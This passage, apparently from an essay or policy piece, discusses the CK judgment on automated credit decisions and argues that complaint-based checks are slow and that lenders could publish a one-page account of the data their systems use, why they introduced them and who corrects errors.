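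But the procedure starts only when somebody complains. CK's dispute was over a contract for €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment. Few people would persist for that long. To protect the public, checks would have to be routine. The defence also depends on a full account existing. For a large neural network there may be no such account, in which case the checker can only test the short version against the network's behaviour.

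A checker also cannot decide for the public whether lenders should favour long-standing customers. To argue about that themselves, people need facts such as what information the system uses, why the lender introduced it and who can correct its mistakes. Participants in the Austrian interviews asked for the same kinds of facts, and a lender could fit them all on one page without revealing its formula.
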